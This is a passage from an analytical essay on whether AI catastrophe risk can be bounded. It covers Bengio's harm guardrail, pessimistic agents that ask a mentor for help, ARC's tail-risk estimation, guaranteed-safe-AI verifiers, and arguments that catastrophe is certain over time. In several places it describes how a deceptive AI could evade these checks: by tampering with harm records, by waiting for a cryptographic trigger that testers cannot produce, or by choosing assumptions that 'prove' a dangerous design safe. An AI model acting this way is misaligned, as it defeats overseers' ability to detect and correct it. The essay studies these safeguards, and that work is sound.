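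When the observations are independent and the true theory isn't on the list, the weight concentrates on whichever theories predict the observations best. That may not help with rare disasters, because a theory could predict ordinary days almost perfectly and leave out earthquakes.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one. The list could contain every theory that a computer program can express, with shorter programs getting more weight. But if each extra bit halves the weight, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write has a prior weight of around 10<sup>−301</sup>, and the floor is lower still. Realizability is then easy to accept, but the bound is useless until a great deal of data has raised the true theory's weight, and nobody could do the calculation anyway.

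The paper treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. It assumes that someone has specified the event, perhaps in ordinary language, and that the theories cover the possible meanings of the words. Developers need what Bengio and colleagues call "a data generating process that produces information about harm", but they don't need to write a formal rule. The paper leaves that process to future work.

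The data may also track recorded harm instead of harm itself. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when harm is recorded. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If an AI tampers with the records, the new data will favour the theory about records. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, both theories will very probably be in the cautious set until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

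Exact calculations are possible only in toy cases like the game. For anything larger, the plan is to train neural networks to estimate the weights and search for cautious theories, but their estimates will contain errors that the AI under supervision might learn to exploit. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, is hopeful that more computing power could bring the estimates closer to the exact answers even without unlimited data, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe more powerful AI makes things worse.

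### Agents that ask for help

An AI can also learn from a human mentor whom people already trust. The guarantee then limits how much more dangerous the AI is than the mentor would be.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of models of the world, weighted by plausibility. At each step, it takes the most plausible models until their weights add up to a fixed share of the total, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It sometimes lets a mentor choose instead, particularly when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, the agent's expected reward at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

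The safety theorem is that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to define the event or know that it is possible, as long as the agent's models are complex enough to recognise it.

The proof uses a rival model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, then predicts that the agent never gets reward again. Until the event happens, no observation can be evidence against this model, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. If the agent's list of plausible models includes it, any plan that causes the event looks worthless in the worst case, and the agent chooses something else or asks for help. The rival model resembles Goodman's hypothesis about emeralds, but here it makes the agent safer.

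This works only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and the rival has a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of failure below 5%, the agent's list must cover 99.99995% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor make every decision for a period could raise the true model's weight. They also say the agent is computationally feasible only when its models are very simple. The theorem doesn't cover events that have already happened or that the mentor causes.

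The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to decide between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment tends to end up destroyed or incapacitated, which is why an agent might leave exploration to a mentor. The paper's agent, Mentee, explores by asking its mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

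*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only imitates a person. It keeps several models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If one model gives action A a probability of 70% and action B 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the agent chooses A 60% of the time and B 30%, and asks the person in the remaining 10% of cases. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge.

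Their main theorem implies that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. But the event must be far less likely than "extremely unlikely" usually means. For example, with two possible actions, a prior weight of 0.01 for the true model of the person, and an α of 0.0005, the formula gives a bound below 100% over 1,000 steps only if the person's chance of causing the event is less than about 10<sup>−1,470,000</sup>. In this example, there is also up to a 5% chance that the imitator at some point stops considering the true model, in which case the bound doesn't apply.

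The imitator did much better in a small simulation than this bound guarantees. It recommended restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is often infeasible for a real person, and they can't offer general guidance on estimating the true model's prior weight.

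Developers can also train an AI to earn rewards while penalising it for straying from what an imitator would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a poor reference because it gives some probability to strange actions it can't rule out, and the AI can exploit them. A pessimistic imitator follows the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do", though it may always need some human help.

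Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and it tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, which is the product of its chances at each step. They prove that in general, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the agent's disadvantage relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help tend to zero as the planned period gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this disadvantage is a total for the whole period, so it doesn't build up over a longer one.

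If the mentor had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some long period, such an agent's chance would be only slightly above 2%. Turning this into an upper bound on risk requires knowing the mentor's chance. That may be possible to estimate for a driver with a long record, but no such record exists for a person directing a superintelligence.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

Testers can't observe a failure that occurs once in a trillion runs, but they might be able to calculate its frequency from the network's weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a plan for this, using the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector, checks each proposal, and the plan is to estimate how often it would flag one without having to find an input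 that leads to a flagged proposal.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which the detector triggers only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

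The method assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The independence assumption was also wrong for the voting programs that failed together. The method therefore produces a best estimate rather than an upper bound, unless someone proves how far off the estimate can be.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proved such a result for one kind of network, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with random weights. In an MLP, every unit in a layer sends its output to every unit in the next. The method starts with how the inputs vary and uses the weights to work out how the activity varies in each layer, through to the output. It tracks averages and correlations and, for more accuracy, some of the ways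 the activity departs from a bell curve.

To reach the same average accuracy, sampling takes time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the number of units in each layer, while this method takes time proportional to *n*. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a high enough accuracy and units that compute polynomials. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method's running time was still often longer than sampling's, because nobody had optimised the code.

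The advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as testing a million inputs, the method could sometimes estimate a one-in-100-million probability to within 30%. But Wu and colleagues prove only that the error is small on average over random networks, so it could be much larger for a particular network.

The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, which are not random. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the next step to be much harder. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models, the group says that even matching sampling on a model with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". A critic points out in *ARC's research agenda* that some of what a language model learns has no underlying explanation to find. For example, "Obama" follows "Barack" because that is the man's name.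 Trying to explain every such fact could use up the available effort before the method reached anything dangerous.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard, but it hopes for estimates good enough to detect an AI that would deliberately cause a catastrophe. Even a very careful deceptive AI might occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. That could happen too rarely for testers to see, but still far more often than an honest AI would cause a catastrophe by accident.

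This wouldn't catch every deceptive AI. An AI might wait before acting until it sees the solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle, which the testers can't produce and wouldn't think to include among the possible inputs. A catastrophe detector that is weaker than the AI may also miss some plans, and nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

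Bengio and colleagues' guardrail belongs to a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions; a safety specification, which defines unacceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks that the system's actions or policy will avoid those outcomes. In the guardrail, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the verifier checks whether the bound is below an agreed level. Bengio and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the programme can succeed.

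In a hypothetical example, an AI controls a medical pump that can give a patient up to 10 milligrams of a drug per hour. According to the world model, the patient's body clears the drug from at least 2 litres of blood per hour. The specification is that the drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed 8 milligrams per litre. At 5 milligrams per litre, the body would remove at least 10 milligrams per hour, which is as much as the pump can supply, so the concentration could not rise further. This proves that, if the world model is correct, the specification is met whatever the AI decides.

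The proof is about a model, and a real patient may not match it. Someone with failing kidneys might clear only half a litre per hour, and the concentration could then rise to 20. The proof would still be valid, but its premise about the clearance rate would be false for that patient.

One reply is that every engineering calculation has this weakness, and engineers deal with it by using cautious models. If the world model allows for clearance as low as half a litre per hour, a limit of 4 milligrams per hour keeps every patient in that range below 8 milligrams per litre. The world model can also contain many theories with different weights, as Bengio's does, so that the calculation includes uncertainty about the world. Both remedies have drawbacks. With a limit of 4 milligrams per hour, patients who need 6 won't get it, and no range of clearance rates accounts for a nurse who connects the wrong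 drug.

The reply works well for pumps because doctors know the main ways a pump can hurt someone. It works less well for an AI that talks to people, writes software and does research, because its effects depend on what people do with its answers. A cautious model of such a system might have to treat almost any outcome as possible, and the verifier would then block almost every action. People could avoid this by giving the AI a narrower job.

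In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. Advanced AI lacks such guarantees because training produces systems that nobody specified by hand, so they call for research into provably safe designs.

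AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Machine-checked proofs about large programs used to take specialists years. If models can write such proofs too, developers could ask for a design and its proof together. As with proof-carrying code, they would have to trust the proof checker but not the model that wrote the proof.

Having to redo the proof for every new version of the code would then matter less. But making proofs easy to produce doesn't supply the missing physical model of the world. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm that a clearance of 2 litres per hour keeps the concentration at or below 5 milligrams per litre, but it couldn't check whether the patient's kidneys achieve that clearance.

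Mathematicians don't have this problem when they check a theorem such as the refutation, because it is about numbers and algorithms, which nobody has to measure. They only have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For a safety proof, people would also have to check that the model fits the world and that the specification rules out everything they want to avoid. They couldn't safely leave this to an AI they don't yet trust, since it could choose assumptions that make a dangerous design easy to "prove" safe. A doctor can read the pump's assumptions and judge whether they fit a patient, but those for a general-purpose AI might be too long for anyone to read, and mistakes in them would limit how low a bound anyone could justify.

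## Arguments that catastrophe becomes certain over time

Even a good bound usually leaves some risk, and small risks add up. Some people conclude that a superintelligence must cause a catastrophe sooner or later, however low its developers keep the risk in any one year. Whether this follows depends on how fast the yearly risk falls.

### The survival product

Divide the future into periods, such as years, and call their hazards *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> and so on. The chance of surviving the first period is 1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>. The chance of surviving the second, given survival of the first, is 1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>, so the chance of surviving both is the product of the two. The chance of surviving *n* periods is

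(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>).

This formula holds even if the periods aren't independent. Each hazard is a probability given survival so far, so we can multiply the chances of surviving each period, using the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities. The formula still applies if a near miss in one year changes the next year's hazard by making people more careful.

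If every hazard is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. An infinite sum makes the chance zero because 1 − *h*, the chance of surviving a period with hazard *h*, is never more than *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>. The chance of surviving *n* periods is therefore at most *e* raised to minus the sum of their hazards, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows toward infinity.

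If the sum is finite, then from some period onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in those periods can't exceed that sum, so anyone who reaches them has a better than even chance of surviving forever. The chance of reaching them is the product of the chances of surviving each earlier period. There are finitely many of these and all are above zero, so the overall chance of surviving forever is above zero too.

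Four examples show how much depends on the rate of decline:

| Hazards | Sum | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | Infinite | 0 |
| 1% in the first year, halving every decade | About 0.15 | About 86% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Infinite | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | About 0.64 | 50% |

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of survival is about 37% after 100 years and 0.004% after 1,000. If the risk instead falls smoothly by half every decade, nearly all of it comes in the first 50 years, and people who survive that period will probably never face a catastrophe.

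In the third example, the chances of surviving each period are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When we multiply them, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of surviving *n* periods. Catastrophe is asymptotically certain even though the hazard falls to zero. In the fourth, the chance of surviving the first three periods is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or 5/8, and further periods bring the product closer to 1/2 but never below it.

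So a risk above zero in every period doesn't make catastrophe certain. The simplest way to prove that it is certain would be to show that the risk in each period never falls below some fixed number above zero.

### The perpetual safety machine

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks how likely it is that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy first asks for the timeframe, and Fridman suggests a hundred years. Yampolskiy then compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. His argument, which he makes at several points in the interview, goes roughly like this:

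1. A superintelligence will keep learning and changing itself, and will keep meeting new situations and hostile people.
2. Verification can get closer and closer to certainty that the system is safe but can never reach it.
3. No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.
4. People can recover from a stolen credit card but not from extinction, so they get only one chance.
5. Therefore nobody can keep a superintelligence safe permanently.

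The third premise is implicit, according to Koçak and colleagues, who reconstructed the argument from the interview.

The first premise provides an endless series of periods, and under the fourth, one failure is enough to end it. The second implies only that the hazard, as far as anyone can tell, is above zero. Only the third could set a minimum above zero for the hazard, and it can't do so alone, because a bug isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Fridman objects that there is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to one that kills billions of people. Yampolskiy replies that the damage is proportional to what a system can do. His reply gives a reason to expect worse failures from more capable systems, but it doesn't establish how often bugs in a superintelligence would be fatal, or whether they would become rarer.

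Yampolskiy also says that if a system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, "you're still going to deal with a problem." That is about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> decisions, but the number alone doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, because the risk also depends on the chance that each decision causes one. If that chance were 10<sup>−18</sup>, the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole century would be about 4%. If it were 10<sup>−21</sup>, the probability would be about 99.7%.

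Doubt about a proof doesn't build up with each decision, so it isn't a rate of this kind either. If a proof that a system will never cause a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake, the risk of catastrophe across all the system's decisions is at most 0.1%.

In an earlier paper, Yampolskiy asserts the missing premise outright. According to his "Fundamental Thesis of Security," every security system will eventually fail, and he adds, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No track record could count against this thesis, because a system that has lasted a thousand years may still fail tomorrow. As a premise, the thesis assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, though it may be a sensible attitude for a security engineer.

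The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't show that the hazard from an AI system can't keep falling. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a law that stops this hazard from falling. The laws of thermodynamics also forbid only machines that do work forever without a supply of energy. A motor can keep a wheel turning for as long as someone pays for the electricity, and people could likewise keep funding safety work.

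Yampolskiy's better argument for a floor is a forecast that defenders can keep up with AI for a while, but that the gap in intelligence will eventually be too big. He says a defender must protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He also says that ten times as much computing power produces more capable AI, but ten times as much money for a safety organisation doesn't produce ten times as much safety. If he is right, the hazard may rise over time, and the probability of catastrophe would then approach 1. But the forecast is an empirical claim about how fast AI capabilities and safety will progress, and it could be false.

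Yann LeCun makes the opposite forecast in Koçak and colleagues' comparison. He expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail, and describes the history of technology as a game of cat and mouse in which countermeasures follow each breakthrough. But if countermeasures only keep pace with threats, the hazard stays level, and catastrophe is still certain in the limit. LeCun can accept this because he thinks people would recover from most failures.

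### A billion self-modifications

The same calculation applies if we count self-modifications instead of years. Suppose each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of making a system catastrophically unsafe, given that none has done so yet. The chance that none of a million modifications does so is about 37%, and for a billion modifications it is about 1 in 10<sup>434</sup>.

*Designing for perpetual control* quotes Yampolskiy's 2024 remark that AI developers hope for a device that guarantees that each new iteration is "just as safe" as the last. This guarantee would be too weak, because if the first version has some chance of causing a catastrophe and every later version is just as safe, the probability of an eventual catastrophe approaches 1. Unless the first version is perfectly safe, later versions have to become safer fast enough that their chances of causing a catastrophe have a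 finite sum.

Statisticians can keep the total chance of error within a fixed limit, even over an endless series of tests, by making each test stricter than the last. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, whereas their version accepts a change if it passes a statistical test showing that it improves performance. The designers first choose a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, such as 5%. The *k*th test may then have an error rate of at most 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These rates never add up to more than 5%, and the chance that at least one test goes wrong is never more than their sum, even if the tests aren't independent. Wu and colleagues point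 out that an error rate above zero on every attempt therefore "does not imply eventual failure with probability one."

Stricter tests need more data, but the increase can be small. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many observations are enough to detect an improvement of a given size. By that formula, the millionth test needs only about four times as much data as the first to have a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of the same size. The amount of data needed rises much faster if the improvements get smaller, since detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as much data.

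In one of their simulations, a program repeatedly adjusted its own settings for a set of numerical problems. Without a proper test, in 76.5% of 2,000 runs it accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the stricter tests, which used shrinking error rates, it never did, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also made no such errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the stricter tests, so the simulation doesn't show that the shrinking error rates were necessary over 40 rounds.

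This method controls a much milder failure than catastrophe. It tests whether average performance on a chosen measure has improved, and a change could raise the average while adding a small chance of disaster. Wu and colleagues say their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses. They also assume the system can't alter the tests or the record of how much of the 5% it has used.

A gate that keeps the sum of its errors finite may also have to reject almost everything. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* studies gates that classify each proposed change as safe or unsafe from features that the two kinds share. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the gate lets through only one in a million unsafe changes, it can let through at most about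 87 in a million safe ones, and a stricter gate would let through fewer of both.

The paper proves that if the gate's error rate falls like 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, or as any other power of *n* with a finite sum, the expected number of improvements it accepts is finite. The paper acknowledges exceptions. If the error rate falls only just fast enough for its sum to be finite, as 1/(*n* (ln *n*)<sup>2</sup>) does, a gate may be able to keep accepting improvements forever.

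The trade-off is also severe over a finite number of steps. If the error rates add up to 1 over a million steps, a classifier of this kind accepts at most about 87 improvements, while the verifier in the paper's comparison accepts 500,000. A total of 1 is also a loose limit, because if every proposal were unsafe, the classifier would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a total of 0.01, the paper's formula allows only about two improvements in a million steps.

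The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes always overlap to a similar extent. A gate can avoid the limit by running progressively longer tests, which make the two easier to tell apart. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for statistical tests whose evidence can never exceed a fixed strength, and say that it needn't apply if the evidence can grow stronger.

Another way to avoid this conclusion is to use a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change. In the paper's example, the original controller always keeps at least some minimum distance from every obstacle. If engineers know how much a change in the controller's parameters can alter its path, they can calculate how large a change is certain to be harmless, and the verifier accepts only changes within that limit. The hazard is zero at every step, so the total is also zero. But this simple verifier measures every change from the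 original controller, so the system can never move far from it, and an endless series of accepted changes may produce very little improvement.

### Is certainty in the limit important?

Any constant yearly risk of extinction makes extinction asymptotically certain, whatever its source. This would be true without any AI if asteroids had a one-in-100-million chance of wiping out humanity each year. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* similarly argues that the same logic applies to humanity, which also seems to be a perpetual learning machine. The size of the yearly risk is therefore what matters. If an AI system added 0.02 percentage points to that risk but removed 0.05 points from other sources, building it would make humanity safer, although extinction would be asymptotically certain either way.

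Small differences in the annual risk of extinction greatly change the chance of long-term survival. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting 100 years but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of lasting 5,000 years is about 61%.

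Philosophers have studied risks that fall over time in a debate about how much good it does to prevent extinction. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same risk, *r*, so humanity survives another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would last five more centuries on average. At 0.1% per century, it would last 999.

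Ord and others don't expect every century to be so dangerous. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations gaining the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. In Thorstad's version of this model, the risk stays high for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level. With a 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 33% chance of surviving five dangerous centuries, but about a 0.0014% chance of surviving 50.

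Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give an economic reason to expect such a drop in the hazard. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so it makes sense for them to spend more on safety. In their model, the hazard can rise with new technology at first and then fall. Whether this would work for AI depends on whether money can buy safety fast enough, which Yampolskiy doubts.

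Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper reports that he examined three arguments for it and found none convincing. He doubts that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. But even if it does, his model has a constant risk afterwards, so the probability of extinction still approaches 1 over time either way. The two sides disagree about whether humanity will last for hundreds of years or millions.

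A commenter on the online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to treating even a 0.01% risk per century as low, because it would leave almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years. The commenter found this absurd, since engineers often make failures thousands of times rarer, and civilization should be harder to break than an aeroplane. The comparison shows that large reductions in risk are possible, but to survive forever, people would have to keep reducing it. Physics may prevent them from doing so indefinitely, because any machine made from a limited amount of matter may have some chance of random failure. I find it plausible that the probability of catastrophe therefore approaches 1 over unlimited time, but we could not infer anything from that about the next thousand years.

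Uncertainty about the hazard also raises the estimated chance of long-term survival. Suppose Stern's 0.1% a year and a lower figure of 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 18%, because it is about 37% at the lower rate and almost zero at the higher one. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give about 0.4%. The longer humanity survives, the more evidence it has that the hazard is low.

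This makes it hard to be nearly certain of eventual catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the hazard will fall fast enough to give humanity an even chance of surviving forever, the probability of eventual catastrophe is at most 95%. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy gives two reasons why his estimate isn't 100%. His argument might contain a mistake, or people might be wise enough to build only narrower AI tools. An estimate of 99.99% leaves one chance in 10,000 for both possibilities together, which seems far too little for an argument that depends on a forecast.

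A safe state might also be permanent. For example, people might prove that a system is safe and prevent any further changes to its code, or agree never to build a superintelligence. If each year there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 4% chance that people reach a state from which catastrophe is impossible, the chance that catastrophe ever happens is one in five. This holds only if the safe state lasts. If a ban had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, people would keep returning to the dangerous state, and the probability of catastrophe would again approach 1 over time.

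This is awkward for Yampolskiy, who says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the only way to win is not to play. He also says that regulation won't help once people can train such systems on a desktop computer. By his own thesis, a permanent ban is another security system that will eventually fail. He could reply that a ban might fail much later than a superintelligence would. That would be a good reason to prefer a ban, but it depends on how soon each would fail, not on whether each eventually will.

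Policy concerns finite periods. Thorstad (2023) criticises calculating the value of preventing extinction from the cumulative risk over the whole future instead of the risk in a given period (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). One generation can do a lot about the risk in its own century and much less about the risk in a million years. If the hazard is 0.01% a year, the risk over a century is about 1%, whether or not later hazards have a finite sum.

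Yampolskiy needs much more than a floor on the hazard. He accepted a timeframe of a hundred years, and by the same calculation, a 99.99% chance of catastrophe in that time would require an average hazard of about 8.8% a year. The argument that no system can be perfectly safe forever gives no reason to choose 8.8% over 0.0001%.

### Agents that have to try everything

In their 2020 paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues proved that any AI agent with a particular guarantee of good performance will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if its environment meets one condition.

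The agent acts in an environment that never restarts. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can follow any rules whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so it may contain traps. Strong asymptotic optimality guarantees that, in every such environment, the agent's expected future reward will eventually come as close as we like to the best available from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because nothing it could do would help. The guarantee is still demanding because it must hold in every computable environment.

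The condition is that the real environment contains no "heaven", a situation in which the agent can expect close to the maximum reward from then on. If the agent found one, it could stop exploring.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times, with bad results each time, and never presses it again although it often has the chance. Another possible environment is identical to the real one until the eleventh press, which leads to maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart without pressing the button again, so it would avoid the button in the second environment too and miss the best reward available, which would violate the guarantee. The agent therefore has to press the button an eleventh time, then a twelfth, and so on without end. The same reasoning applies to any plan a computer could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

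Some of these plans may destroy the agent. Suppose it keeps getting opportunities to try a plan with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it. The guarantee forces the agent to take infinitely many of these opportunities, and its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which tends to zero. As in the constant-hazard example, the risk on each attempt never falls below a fixed floor.

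The agent can survive only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself even if it tried would have lost most of its abilities. They note that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm. They also prove a version of the theorem for a weaker guarantee, that the agent is close to optimal on average over time. In this version, the agent is either destroyed or stops getting regular opportunities to destroy itself.

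A sensible agent gives up the guarantee of eventually acting optimally and accepts that it might be missing out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected reward given its beliefs, may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. The second action is worth trying at the beginning. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, so the agent has no reason to try again.

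The theorem is about the agent's fate and doesn't imply that humanity is doomed. It covers any event that would show up in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, which might include human extinction. In that case, it would imply that the agent either causes extinction or loses the opportunity to cause it, and people want the second outcome. An agent that explores this recklessly might well lose the opportunity by destroying itself first. Developers also don't need to promise that an agent will become optimal in every computable environment, and nobody has given such a guarantee for today's language models.

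## The argument that machine needs would end human life

Anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain in the long run has to explain why the hazard can't fall fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen offer an evolutionary explanation: machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually change in whatever ways help them persist, and the conditions that suit machines would eventually kill people. They call this substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, mostly silicon and metal for machines and organic molecules for people.

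### The premises

Ellen explained the argument in his 2023 essay, and Will Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, divided it into nine steps. In brief, it goes like this:

1. The AI is "self-sufficient learning machinery": artificial parts that keep learning, and that maintain and replace one another without human help.
2. The parts vary. They wear out, learn new code and connect in new ways, with effects that nobody, including the AI, can fully foresee.
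3. Some of these effects help parts to last longer or to make more copies. Selection favours those parts, whatever goals the designers intended.
4. Artificial parts need conditions that are lethal to organic life.
5. A control system can detect and correct only some of the machinery's effects, and too few to hold back this selection.
6. The machinery therefore makes the Earth uninhabitable, and people die out.

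The first premise does not cover any present AI, because people still build the data centres, mine the metals and run the power stations. Ellen's nearest example is an economy that has automated every stage of its own production. *Limits to Control*, a reference page for this field of research, sets a low standard of safety, counting AI as safe if it keeps the environment within the range of conditions that humans need to survive.

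Ellen claims that nobody can give a sound statistical guarantee that the risk of extinction from such machinery will stay below any reasonable ceiling. He calls this "uncontainability", although Yampolskiy uses that word for the narrower problem of confining an AI to a box. Ellen also claims that extinction is asymptotically certain in the long term, which he says means infinite time in theory but decades to centuries in practice.

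### Selection without a plan

A more familiar argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that an AI planning how to reach almost any goal has a reason to acquire money, computers and power, because they would help. If designers could give the AI goals that ruled out harming people, this danger would largely disappear.

Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require the AI to want anything. Suppose a thousand automated factories adjust their designs by trial and error, and one happens to use a sealant that gives off a toxic gas. If the gas also slows rust in nearby machines, that factory's machines will last longer, and its design may spread even though no machine planned to poison the air.

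Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. Petillo compares it to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to multiply out of control, but a few escape and kill the body they depend on.

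If the argument is right, good goals at the start aren't enough, because selection can change the machinery later. Petillo therefore adds to the usual requirements for safe AI that a system must remain safe at scale and over the long term.

### Must correction fail?

Petillo's version of the fifth premise is that preserving an AI's values takes more control than any system could have. He says proving this is beyond the scope of his summary. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that the reasoning was unfamiliar and took long conversations to explain.

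Ellen argues that to control its effects, an AI has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goals, and act to correct any difference. According to Ellen, something is lost at each step, and the losses multiply. If each of the five steps dealt properly with 90% of the effects that matter, the whole process would deal with only about 59%.

But the process also repeats. If a lasting effect has a 59% chance of being corrected in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of remaining uncorrected after ten rounds is about 1 in 7,500. The rounds may not be independent, since a sensor that can't detect a gas today won't detect it tomorrow either. Ellen needs to show that dangerous effects will fall into permanent blind spots.

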